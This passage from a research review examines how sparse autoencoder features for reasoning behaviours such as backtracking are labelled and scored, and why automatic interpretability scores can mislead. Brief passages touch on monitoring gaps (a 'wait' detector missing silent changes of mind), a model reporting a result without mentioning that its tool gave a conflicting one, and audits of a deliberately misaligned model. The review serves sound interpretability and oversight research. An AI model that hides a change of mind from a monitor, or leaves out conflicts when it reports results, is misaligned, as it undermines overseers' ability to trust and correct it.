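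The passages were also written by a language model and describe people revising their plans, and the model that processes them is a base model. Nobody has yet run the same test on a reasoning model's own traces. A feature that misses a third of reworded passages might well fail the standard set by Ma and colleagues too, which suggests that the standard is stricter than many uses of a label require.

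### Backtracking without words

A feature that tracks words may still matter for reasoning. Galichin and colleagues found that banning reasoning words lowered accuracy, and Fang and colleagues found that adding "wait" corrected some wrong answers.

Ma and colleagues agree that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed, but they object to naming a feature after a behaviour when it tracks only the word. The distinction matters in practice because a monitor that relies on a "wait" detector would miss a model that changes its mind without saying so.

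*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) finds backtracking in models that do their working in internal states instead of written text. It counts a backtrack when a model favours one answer for at least three steps, then favours another for at least three steps and ends on that one. One version of the model backtracked on 32% of the problems. In 72% of the backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The model moved to the correct answer 52% of the time.

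The paper also reports 34% higher accuracy on problems where the model backtracked, and attributes this to the revisions. The comparison can't show that the revisions caused the difference, because the problems where the model backtracks may differ from the others.

The definition is still useful because it doesn't depend on any particular word. To adapt it to a model that writes out its reasoning, researchers could stop a trace after each sentence, have the model answer immediately, and record where its preferred answer changes. The label "backtracking" would have much stronger support if a feature fired at those changes whether or not the model wrote "wait", and didn't fire when the model wrote "wait" without changing its answer.

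## How labels are written and scored

Ma and colleagues' search for counterexamples took up to ten rounds of writing and testing per feature, which is too slow for a dictionary of 65,536 features. Most SAE feature labels come from a faster automatic process in which one language model writes a label and another grades how well it predicts where the feature fires. A wrong label can score very well if what it describes usually appears with the real trigger, as doubt does with the word "wait".

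### From passages to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source, three-step pipeline that the research group EleutherAI develops under the name Delphi.

1. The model under study reads 10 million tokens of web text, and the pipeline records how strongly each feature fires on each token.
2. For each feature, the pipeline picks 32-token passages in which the feature fires, marks the tokens responsible and lists their strengths.
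3. A large Llama model reads the passages and writes a short label for what they have in common.

Labels written from only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be precise but to fit only those passages. Labels written from passages sampled across all activation strengths cover more but can become too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that 32 tokens are too few for features with complicated patterns. This is a serious problem for backtracking, because 32 tokens around a "Wait" may show the abandoned method or the new one but will seldom show both.

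The choice of text also matters. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the 131,000 features never fired on the sampled text. A feature that fires only in long reasoning traces could easily be missed in the same way.

### Four ways to score a label

- Simulation: a language model reads the label and predicts the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. If a feature has strengths 0, 6, 2 and 0 on four tokens and the prediction is 0, 8, 0 and 4, the score is 0.74.
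- Detection: a judge, which is also a language model, reads the label and several passages and decides which passages activate the feature. It doesn't have to find the right token.
- Fuzzing: the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. This helps to show whether the judge is right for the right reason.
- Intervention: the researchers steer the model with the feature and check whether the resulting text makes the label more probable. If a language model gives the label a probability of 0.02 after reading the steered text and 0.005 after reading unsteered text, the score is the logarithm of 0.02/0.005, or about 1.4.

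Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. Detection and fuzzing require only a yes or no for each passage, and many recent studies use them.

### A worked detection score

Suppose a feature fires only on the word "wait", and the pipeline has labelled it "the model doubts its previous step". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a typical test, with 50 passages that activate a feature and 50 random ones that do not. The score is the share of the 100 that the judge sorts correctly.

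Suppose all the passages come from reasoning traces. The 50 that activate the feature all contain "wait". In 47 of them, the word introduces doubt about what the model has just written, and the judge correctly answers yes. The other three quote a problem about waiting times, and the judge wrongly answers no. The judge correctly answers no for 49 of the 50 random passages. The remaining one contains "on reflection, that can't be right", which the judge classifies as doubt although the feature is inactive. The label scores (47 + 49)/100, or 96%.

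A feature that really does track doubt could have the same label. In this example, the doubt is explicit in 45 of the feature's 50 passages. In the other five, the model only recomputes a number that looked too large, and a judge that sees only 32 tokens misses the doubt. If the judge classifies all 50 random passages correctly, the label scores 95%.

| | Feature that fires on "wait" | Feature that fires on doubt |
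|---|---|---|
| Activating passages sorted correctly | 47 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Random passages sorted correctly | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Detection score | 96% | 95% |

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Doubt is easier to spot when the word "wait" marks it, and the word detector fires only on those cases. Features of a normally trained SAE scored about 90% on average in *Sanity Checks*, so someone who saw 96% would have no reason to check further.

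The other three scores would probably also miss the mistake. In fuzzing, the judge would accept marks on "wait" and reject marks elsewhere. In simulation, a model given the doubt label would predict high strengths on "wait". Amplifying the feature would fill the text with "wait", which would make a label about doubt more probable.

Better-chosen passages would show that the label is too broad. If the 50 random passages all expressed doubt in different words, the judge would wrongly answer yes to all 50, and the score would fall to 47%. Random sampling rarely picks such passages.

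### Scores for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. A Llama model labelled 100 features per SAE and judged the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models, and the gap was smallest for the largest models.

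In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave every word a fresh random code each time it appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance. This suggests why features from an ordinary random network can score well. The network still receives the same code for "papers" every time and passes on a scrambled but recognisable version. An SAE can learn a feature for that word from it, and such a feature is easy to label.

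Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In the random copies, most features fired on one token or a few. A high score for a feature that fires on "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything about reasoning, since an untrained network could produce such a feature. The score would be stronger evidence if the feature fired on many differently worded doubts.

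*Sanity Checks* keeps the trained model but restricts how the SAE can learn. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.88 on detection, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. However, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 0.6 of its length in other directions, which leaves plenty of room for learning. In a stricter version, the encoder kept its random values, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The scores therefore do respond to training, but not very much.

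### Rankings that change with the sample

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time and measured how consistent the scores were with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

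If scores have a variance of 0.01 between features and 0.03 between runs for a single feature, the ICC is 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues consider an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of 0.75 or more good. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
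| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a label hardly affects its simulation or detection scores, but drawing new passages from the same text changes them greatly. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Scores also disagreed between text collections. This may be partly because a feature really behaves differently on encyclopedia articles and on computer code, but scores disagreed even between two collections of general web text.

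For most of the scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. With 250 features, two random top tens share 0.4 features on average. The average score over all features stayed fairly steady, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. The inconsistency may arise partly because the features do not differ much in quality, which also lowers the ICC. Whatever the cause, a researcher who scores 200 candidate reasoning features once and publishes the best ten might have published a different ten after another draw.

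### One label for many features

An accurate label can fail to distinguish its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had labelled 101 features "plural nouns".

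Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves a reader with about seven equally likely candidates. Detection scores can't reveal this ambiguity, because two features that fire on the same passages and have the same label get the same score.

The figure somewhat overstates the problem because the features come from many layers of two models, and a concept such as plural nouns may well have a feature in each of them. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often but did not test any.

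A single label can also fit many reasoning features. Galichin and colleagues sorted 46 features into three categories, an average of about 15 per category. In Hu and colleagues' transcoders, "promotes hesitation words" would be a correct label for 4,812 features.

### When experts score worse than the machine

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a post on the forum LessWrong, checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE against labels of their own. They rejected 19 of the 50 (38%). Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The standard was strict, since they rejected any label that failed even one of their five criteria.

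To write better labels, they then built an agent, a language model with tools that could fetch weaker activations, write test sentences, steer the model and score its own draft labels. Interpretability researchers also labelled features by hand. The table gives average scores in percent for the 27 features that all three methods labelled. The embedding score uses a small model to compare the label's meaning with that of each passage.

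| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The experts trailed the agent and Delphi by 23 to 27 points on detection and by 14 to 16 points on the average score. The post's summary mixes the two measures, comparing the experts' detection score of 58% with average scores of 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi.

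The experts' labels were not obviously worse than Delphi's, even where they scored much lower. For one feature, the expert described it as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. For another feature, the expert recognised that it anticipates a word related to applications. That label scored 55%, against 85.5% for a Delphi label that described only the input. Parkhamchuk and Payne explain that careful labels also cover the weak and messy activations, and that the added qualifications confuse the judge.

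They also take the results as weak evidence that many SAE features may have no clean one-sentence description. That could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but not why the experts did so much worse than both. A likelier cause is the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that had to apply labels the experts wrote for human readers.

Other results also suggest that the scores reward the wrong things. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the best-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. The agent once took 45 attempts at rewording a label to raise its score by 2%. Features that fire mostly on a single token had the highest attainable scores, averaging 92%, compared with 77% for the most diffuse features. By this evidence, an accurate label for a reasoning feature, such as "fires on 'Wait' at the start of a sentence, usually before a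 recheck, sometimes before a new idea", would score lower than "the word 'wait'".

Cost is another obstacle. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so labelling an SAE with 65,536 features would cost roughly $26,000 to $111,000.

### Harder tests and labels that need no words

One fix is to replace the random passages with similar sentences that don't activate the feature, which *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses. That paper also writes labels in several parts, for features that respond to more than one thing, and refines them through a branching search. Both changes improved the labels. A label in parts could list "the word 'wait'" and "expressions of doubt" separately, so that researchers could test both, reject one and keep the other.

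McCann proposes a similar test against neighbouring features but has not yet run it. The judge has to distinguish passages that activate one feature from passages that activate its closest neighbour, so the label "plural nouns" would score about 50% if it described both features. He estimates the test would cost about 32 times as much as ordinary detection.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores together. Clarity measures whether passages written from the label activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether natural passages that express the concept activate it more than others do. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept, and faithfulness whether amplifying the feature produces more of the concept. Among existing labels for single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the tenth with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than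 the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Clarity could catch the mislabelled "wait" detector, unless the language model that writes the test passages itself expresses doubt mainly with "wait".

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) scores features without labels. A judge sees five passages with marked tokens, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 105 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, people succeeded 64% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Because the score doesn't depend on a labeller's wording, it can show that a feature has a consistent pattern, but not what the pattern is. A feature that fires on "wait" would pass easily, because four of the five passages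 would have that word marked.

Other labels describe what a feature makes the model write. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma 2 9B feature that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text it fires on, and its detection score was only 0.6. They argue that such features are easier to label by their effect, and that the label then rests on causal evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind and that all the automatic methods labelled them wrongly. The agent could have found the effects by steering, but it seldom did because steering didn't raise its scores. For many features in this report, "makes the next word 'wait' more likely" would be a correct, if modest, label of this type that makes no untested claim about doubt.

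### Turning activations directly into text

Some researchers train a language model to describe internal activity directly, without example passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026) add a feature's direction to a model's activations while the model reads a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to write the feature's label. They took the training labels from Neuronpedia and kept only those that a language model rated as good.

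The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, was trained on 48,000 labelled features from layer 16. On new features, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% of the time, or 56% for labels that met a stricter standard. Agreement reached 81% among the low-numbered features, which this kind of SAE relies on most. Without training, agreement was below 3%. Agreement was lower in deeper layers, ranging from 44% to 60% at layer 40, about two thirds of the way through the model. Most reported reasoning features come from the middle of a model or later.

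Meng and colleagues point out that a label can match Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's labels are themselves guesses from example passages. If Neuronpedia's pipeline tends to label "wait" detectors as doubt, the new model can learn to do the same. In a few hand-picked cases, though, the new model's labels were more literal. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new model labelled it "forever", the word on which the feature fires most strongly. Many reasoning features may need their labels corrected in the same way.

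*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study without using labels. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance. The text describes one token's whole activation rather than a single SAE feature.

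Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the "rabbit" planning experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. The text produced from the model's activations at the line break already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited this text to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

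In another of their examples, which comes close to verification, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at its own answer. An attribution graph, built by a separate method, supported this.

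But the texts also contain false statements. For example, a text may mention a book on the prompt's subject that does not appear in the prompt. Statements are more often true when they describe general themes rather than specific details, and when they recur on neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for statements about the prompt, which anyone can check against the prompt. A statement about the model's thinking, like "The model doubts its previous step", would need separate evidence, such as a steering experiment.

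Anthropic nevertheless used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In a separate test, AI agents that could read these texts outperformed the baselines at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for themes rather than individual claims, and use them to form hypotheses to test by other methods.

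### What changes with a reasoning model

Nearly all of these results come from models that do not write long reasoning before they answer. The studies of scores and labels used Pythia, SmolLM2, Apertus, Gemma and Llama models. The work on natural-language autoencoders is a partial exception because it used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which can reason at length, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test how well the autoencoders' texts describe backtracking.

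The closest equivalent for SAE features in reasoning models is Venhoff and colleagues' consistency score, which applies detection to sentences. It has the same weakness, since a judge could correctly sort sentences into "Reevaluation Signals" just by looking for "Wait, but".

The mismatch that weakens contrastive selection can also inflate detection scores for reasoning features. If the comparison passages come from ordinary web text, the judge can tell them from reasoning traces by subject and tone, and almost any label that mentions reasoning will score well. "Doubts its previous step", "plans the next step" and "checks a result" could all score above 90% for the same feature. Detection can separate these labels only if the comparison passages come from the same traces as the passages that activate the feature.

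## How much of a label comes from the labeller

The labeller makes several decisions before a label can be scored. These decisions differ so much across studies of backtracking, verification and planning that the same sentence can get a different label in each study.

### Where the labeller comes in

Every study involves at least some of these choices:

- The vocabulary. Galichin and colleagues picked their ten words by hand from a ranked list. Fang and colleagues marked passages in the model's answers that showed each strategy, listed the 20 most frequent words in each set of passages, and kept the ones they thought most representative.
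- The categories. Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues wrote their definitions of behaviours before choosing any features. Galichin and colleagues settled on theirs while reading features, but only features that fire around the ten words had reached that stage.
- The text shown to the judge. GPT-5 saw one step at a time in RISE, the judges in SAE-Steering compared continuations of 512 tokens, and o4-mini saw 200 separate sentences for each of Venhoff and colleagues' groups.
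- The judge, which is usually a language model following the researchers' written definitions.
- The features to keep. Galichin and colleagues kept 46 of 200 candidates, and SAE-Steering's main test uses one feature per strategy. Venhoff and colleagues keep every group, but they chose the number of groups using scores from language models.

In SAE-Steering, a person decides which passages show backtracking. Keywords from those passages determine the candidate features, and a judge picks the best one using a written definition of backtracking. The label "backtracking" therefore exists before anyone looks at a feature. The experiment can show that the feature makes the model write text that fits the definition, but not that such text forms a single category within the model.

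### One word, several categories

The table shows how the studies divide reasoning into categories and where two common words fall. The entries for Venhoff and colleagues come from the group descriptions that o4-mini wrote.

| Study | Categories | "Alternatively" | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | Uncertainty, exploration, reflection | Exploration | On the word list, without a category |
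| Zhang and colleagues (RISE) | Reflection, backtracking, others | Backtracking | Reflection |
| Fang and colleagues (SAE-Steering) | Problem understanding, planning, backtracking, verification, hypothesis reasoning | On no keyword list | On no keyword list |
| Venhoff and colleagues, 8B distilled model | 15 groups | Listing Additional Considerations, or a group for legal hypotheses | Self-Checking |
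| Venhoff and colleagues, 14B distilled model | 5 groups | Conditional Reasoning | Metacognitive Markers |
| Venhoff and colleagues, 32B distilled model | 15 groups | Enumerating Additional Factors | Verifying Intermediate Results, or Enumerating Additional Factors |

RISE's keyword list also treats "another approach", "another way" and "another method" as signs of backtracking. SAE-Steering lists "another" and "approach" under verification. Its backtracking keywords, such as "initial" and "back", have no words in common with RISE's.

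This conflict affects the example Fang and colleagues use to show that their features do more than promote keywords. The model has found one answer, 132, and is checking for a smaller one when steering makes it write "Alternatively, maybe I can think of another approach". They count this as verification, but it contains two of the signs of backtracking on RISE's list.

Both readings follow from reasonable definitions. SAE-Steering counts checking a conclusion by a different method as verification, while RISE counts proposing a new strategy to replace the current one as backtracking. The better fit depends on whether the model still treats 132 as the answer, and the printed passage ends before this becomes clear.

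The disagreement goes beyond this example. Fang and colleagues also print five steered continuations of a single geometry problem, one for each strategy. The table shows how each begins and which class RISE's keywords would assign to that opening.

| Strategy that the feature should produce | Opening of the steered text | Class by RISE's keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | "Let me think again." | Reflection |
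| Planning | "Let me check one more thing." | Reflection |
| Backtracking | "Actually, let me recall that in the initial calculation" | Others |
| Verification | "Let me think about another approach." | Backtracking |
| Hypothesis reasoning | "Let me think again." | Reflection |

Under RISE's keywords, the only opening that would count as backtracking comes from the verification feature. The opening from the backtracking feature would count as neither backtracking nor reflection, though it does contain "initial", one of the keywords that Fang and colleagues used to find backtracking features. The comparison is rough, because RISE's labels come from GPT-5 and not from the keyword list, and SAE-Steering's judges read far more than the opening. Still, the rises in "backtracking" in the two studies may be changes in different kinds of text, so the results do not confirm each other.

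### What agreement between labellers measures

Researchers usually defend their labels by showing that different labellers agree. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the keyword list. Every pair gave the same label to more than 85% of steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%.

These figures look less impressive once we allow for chance. Suppose that 80% of steps belong to "others", 12% to reflection and 8% to backtracking, and that two labellers both use the labels in these proportions. If they assigned labels at random, they would still agree on

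0.80² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.661

or about 66% of steps. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the labellers use:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 85% observed agreement, κ = (0.85 − 0.661) / (1 − 0.661) ≈ 0.56, which people usually call moderate. With 94%, κ is about 0.82. The true proportions may differ, but any scheme in which most steps are "others" will have high raw agreement.

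Even kappa may not show how well labellers agree on a rare class. With the proportions above, each labeller would mark 80 of 1,000 steps as backtracking. If they agree on 850 steps overall, they could agree on all 80 backtracking steps, with every disagreement between other classes, or on as few as 5, with every disagreement between backtracking and "others". Kappa is 0.56 in both cases. To know whether the backtracking label is reliable, we need the overlap for backtracking alone.

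Fang and colleagues compared their language-model judges with three human annotators, who looked at 200 steered texts, 40 per strategy, next to the unsteered versions and decided whether steering had made the strategy more explicit. The judges matched the human verdicts 82% of the time. Agreement was lowest for planning, at 75%, and was 83% for backtracking and 85% for verification.

Agreement among the annotators was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The 82% match rate between judges and people isn't corrected for chance, so the two numbers aren't comparable. If people and judges each answered yes for 76% of the texts, about SAE-Steering's average success rate on AIME, an 82% match would give a kappa of only about 0.51. For planning, the 75% match rate means that the judges differed from people on 10 of 40 texts. If the judges counted all 10 as successes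 and people rejected them, the success rate in that sample would be 25 points lower by people's labels.

The annotators also decided only whether a text fits SAE-Steering's description of a strategy. Their agreement is evidence that the judges apply this description correctly, but not that the description itself is right. Given RISE's definitions, the same annotators and judges might agree equally well that the sentence about "another approach" is backtracking.

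Galichin and colleagues checked their interpretations of 46 features by steering with each one at strengths from −4 to 4 and having GPT-4o describe what changed. GPT-4o placed all but five in groups related to reasoning. But the researchers tested only features they had already approved. Without the same test on some of the 154 rejected candidates, or on random features, we don't know how readily GPT-4o would describe any steered reasoning trace in such terms.

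### How labellers come to share an error

Labellers who work from the same incomplete evidence can agree and all be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that RISE's judges read 100 steps that begin with "Alternatively". In 60 of them the model abandons its method, and in the other 40 it uses a second method to confirm a result that it keeps. Because the judges see each step on its own, they have little evidence except the opening word. If GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude and the keyword list all label every step "backtracking", they agree perfectly, but each mislabels 40 steps.

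Instructions can also lead different judges to make the same errors. GPT-4o, using the categories from *Thought Anchors*, labelled the sentence that switches to decimal conversion in the hexadecimal trace as planning, but that sentence opens with "Alternatively", one of RISE's keywords for backtracking. The categories given to a judge can therefore matter more than the choice of model, and testing three models with the same instructions does not reveal this.

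GPT-5 and the keyword list may agree closely because the words are reliable signs of the behaviours, or because GPT-5 is relying on the words. The steps where GPT-5 and the list disagree would help to decide between these explanations. If GPT-5 is tracking behaviour, the word should be misleading in those steps, as when "Alternatively" introduces a confirmation. A person would have to read those steps in context, but agreement is above 85%, so they make up less than 15% of the total.

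Until someone does this, most of a feature's apparent match with "backtracking" could come from firing on a short list of phrases.

### Naming the groups afterwards

Venhoff and colleagues try to avoid the problem by letting the SAE form groups first and naming them later. They argue that because the SAE discovers the categories, the naming step "does not reintroduce top-down assumptions" about which mechanisms should exist.

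This is partly right. o4-mini did not label any of the distilled models' groups "backtracking", as it probably would have if its labels simply reflected what researchers expect to find.

But the prompt does bring in assumptions. It tells o4-mini that the sentences share a role in the reasoning, and it has an optional section for five example categories. The published version has only a placeholder there, but o4-mini's descriptions may show what the examples were. They end by listing what a group excludes, and the same five items keep recurring: planning future steps, expressing uncertainty, proposing hypotheses, stating assumptions and recalling definitions.

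These exclusions appear even when no group matches them. None of the ten groups for the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model is for uncertainty, hypotheses or assumptions, yet the description of its calculation group excludes sentences that "introduce assumptions, recall definitions, or express uncertainty". The prompt covers one group at a time, so o4-mini could not have inferred this list by comparing groups. The list must have come from the prompt or from what o4-mini learned about reasoning in training.

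The exclusions also affect the consistency and independence scores, because the judge bases both on the descriptions. Descriptions that each rule out the same standard list of functions tend to look distinct and precise, regardless of what the SAE found.

Venhoff and colleagues also compared o4-mini's names with a person's. One annotator read the sentences in 15 groups from the same 7-billion-parameter model and wrote a title and description for each group without seeing o4-mini's. The paper reports that 14 of the 15 match, eight exactly and six partially.

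In the partial matches, the person tended to name the subject, as in "Calculate physical properties", where o4-mini named a function, as in "Applying Known Formulas". In the one outright disagreement, the person wrote "Logical & Combinatorial Statements" and o4-mini wrote "Stating Intermediate Results". Venhoff and colleagues prefer o4-mini's versions because they describe the reasoning function that the method needs. But the check should establish whether a group represents a function or a subject. If only exact matches count, the person and o4-mini agree on 53% of the groups.

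The model did less well at judging than at naming. People's agreement with the judges that scored consistency, completeness and independence was between 0.45 and 0.52, measured by kappa or correlation, though it rose to 0.80 and 0.92 for clearly defined groups. The judge that marked mathematics answers as right or wrong reached a kappa of 0.88, which suggests that judging whether an answer is correct is much easier than judging what a sentence is for.

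Venhoff and colleagues generated each set of titles five times. Publishing the differences between the five versions would be an easy way to show how much a name depends on the run. Repeating the process without the examples or the word "function" would show how much it depends on the prompt.

### The same meaning in two scripts

A stronger test changes the text without changing its meaning and checks whether the label still holds. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) does this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, so nobody has to judge whether the two versions of a sentence mean the same thing.

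Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model in the sense used here. For each version he recorded which SAE features were active on the last token. He then measured the overlap between two versions as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. If two versions activate 15 features each and share 10, the overlap is 10/20, or 0.5.

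The features carried over fairly well. Averaged over all layers, the overlap was 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts. It was 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, which share only their meaning, and 0.13 between unrelated sentences.

The labels did worse. Karne selected features that fired on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and whose Neuronpedia labels describe a subject rather than a language or style. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it didn't fire.

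| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian text in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin script. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

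Two labellers, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, produced the same pattern, with ratios of 1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53. Karne concludes that the problem is in the features, not in either labeller. Either way, the labellers' agreement did not reveal where a label failed. Both wrote "diseases and conditions" for a feature that missed a sentence about infectious diseases in Latin-script Serbian. The label described what the feature responds to in the passages they saw, but those passages could not show where it stops responding.

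The numbers probably overstate the gap between languages. Selecting features that fire on the English and Russian versions favours those languages, as Karne acknowledges, though it favours neither Serbian script. Checking only the last token also misses any feature that fired earlier in the sentence, and a related feature may have fired in place of a missing one.

The equivalent of a change of script for a backtracking feature would be the same change of course expressed without "wait" or "alternatively". Ma and colleagues use rewording to test this, but no fixed rule turns one wording of a change of course into another. A person or a language model has to decide whether the paraphrase still contains the change of course, so the test again depends on a labeller's judgement.

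### Defining backtracking by a change of answer

One way to avoid relying on a labeller is to define backtracking as a lasting change in the model's most probable answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* does this for a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing text. The model passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly, 30 times in these experiments. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the state after any pass into probabilities for the possible answers.

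The old answer and the new one must each lead for at least three passes in a row, and the model must end on the new one. The cases come from 260 four-choice questions with plausible wrong options, each asked with 25 orderings of the options, and 32% of the cases meet this rule.

Anyone who applies the rule to the same probabilities gets the same result. The rule still depends on human choices, but these are a few numbers that other researchers can vary.

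The rule sets no minimum size for an option's lead. Early on, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the four options. If option A leads with 0.27 for three passes, and option B then moves from 0.26 to 0.80 and stays there, the rule counts a backtrack, although A was barely ahead. Some of the 32% may be cases like this. Requiring the first option to reach a probability of 0.5 would exclude them, and reporting the rate at several such thresholds would show how much they affect it.

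The rule would also settle some disputes between definitions if it were applied to a written trace. In Fang and colleagues' example, the model tries "another approach". That approach is a check if 132 remains the model's preferred answer, and a change of course if the answer moves to another number and stays there.

The rule and a reader would label other passages differently too. In the hexadecimal trace, the model's answer would probably change from 20 to 19 only when the decimal conversion produces a result, several sentences after the "Alternatively" that begins the conversion. A feature that starts the switch would therefore fire too early to match the change in answer, and researchers would have to look for it in the preceding sentences. The rule also counts correcting an arithmetic slip as backtracking, even if the model keeps its method.

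It misses some backtracking. If a model abandons a line of algebra before it has a candidate answer, there is no change of answer to detect, and this may be common in long mathematical problems without answer options. Switching to another method and reaching the same answer would not count either.

Verification and planning need their own definitions, because confirming a result or writing out a plan doesn't change the answer. For planning, researchers could compare the steps a model lists with the steps it then carries out, but someone would still have to decide when two steps are the same.
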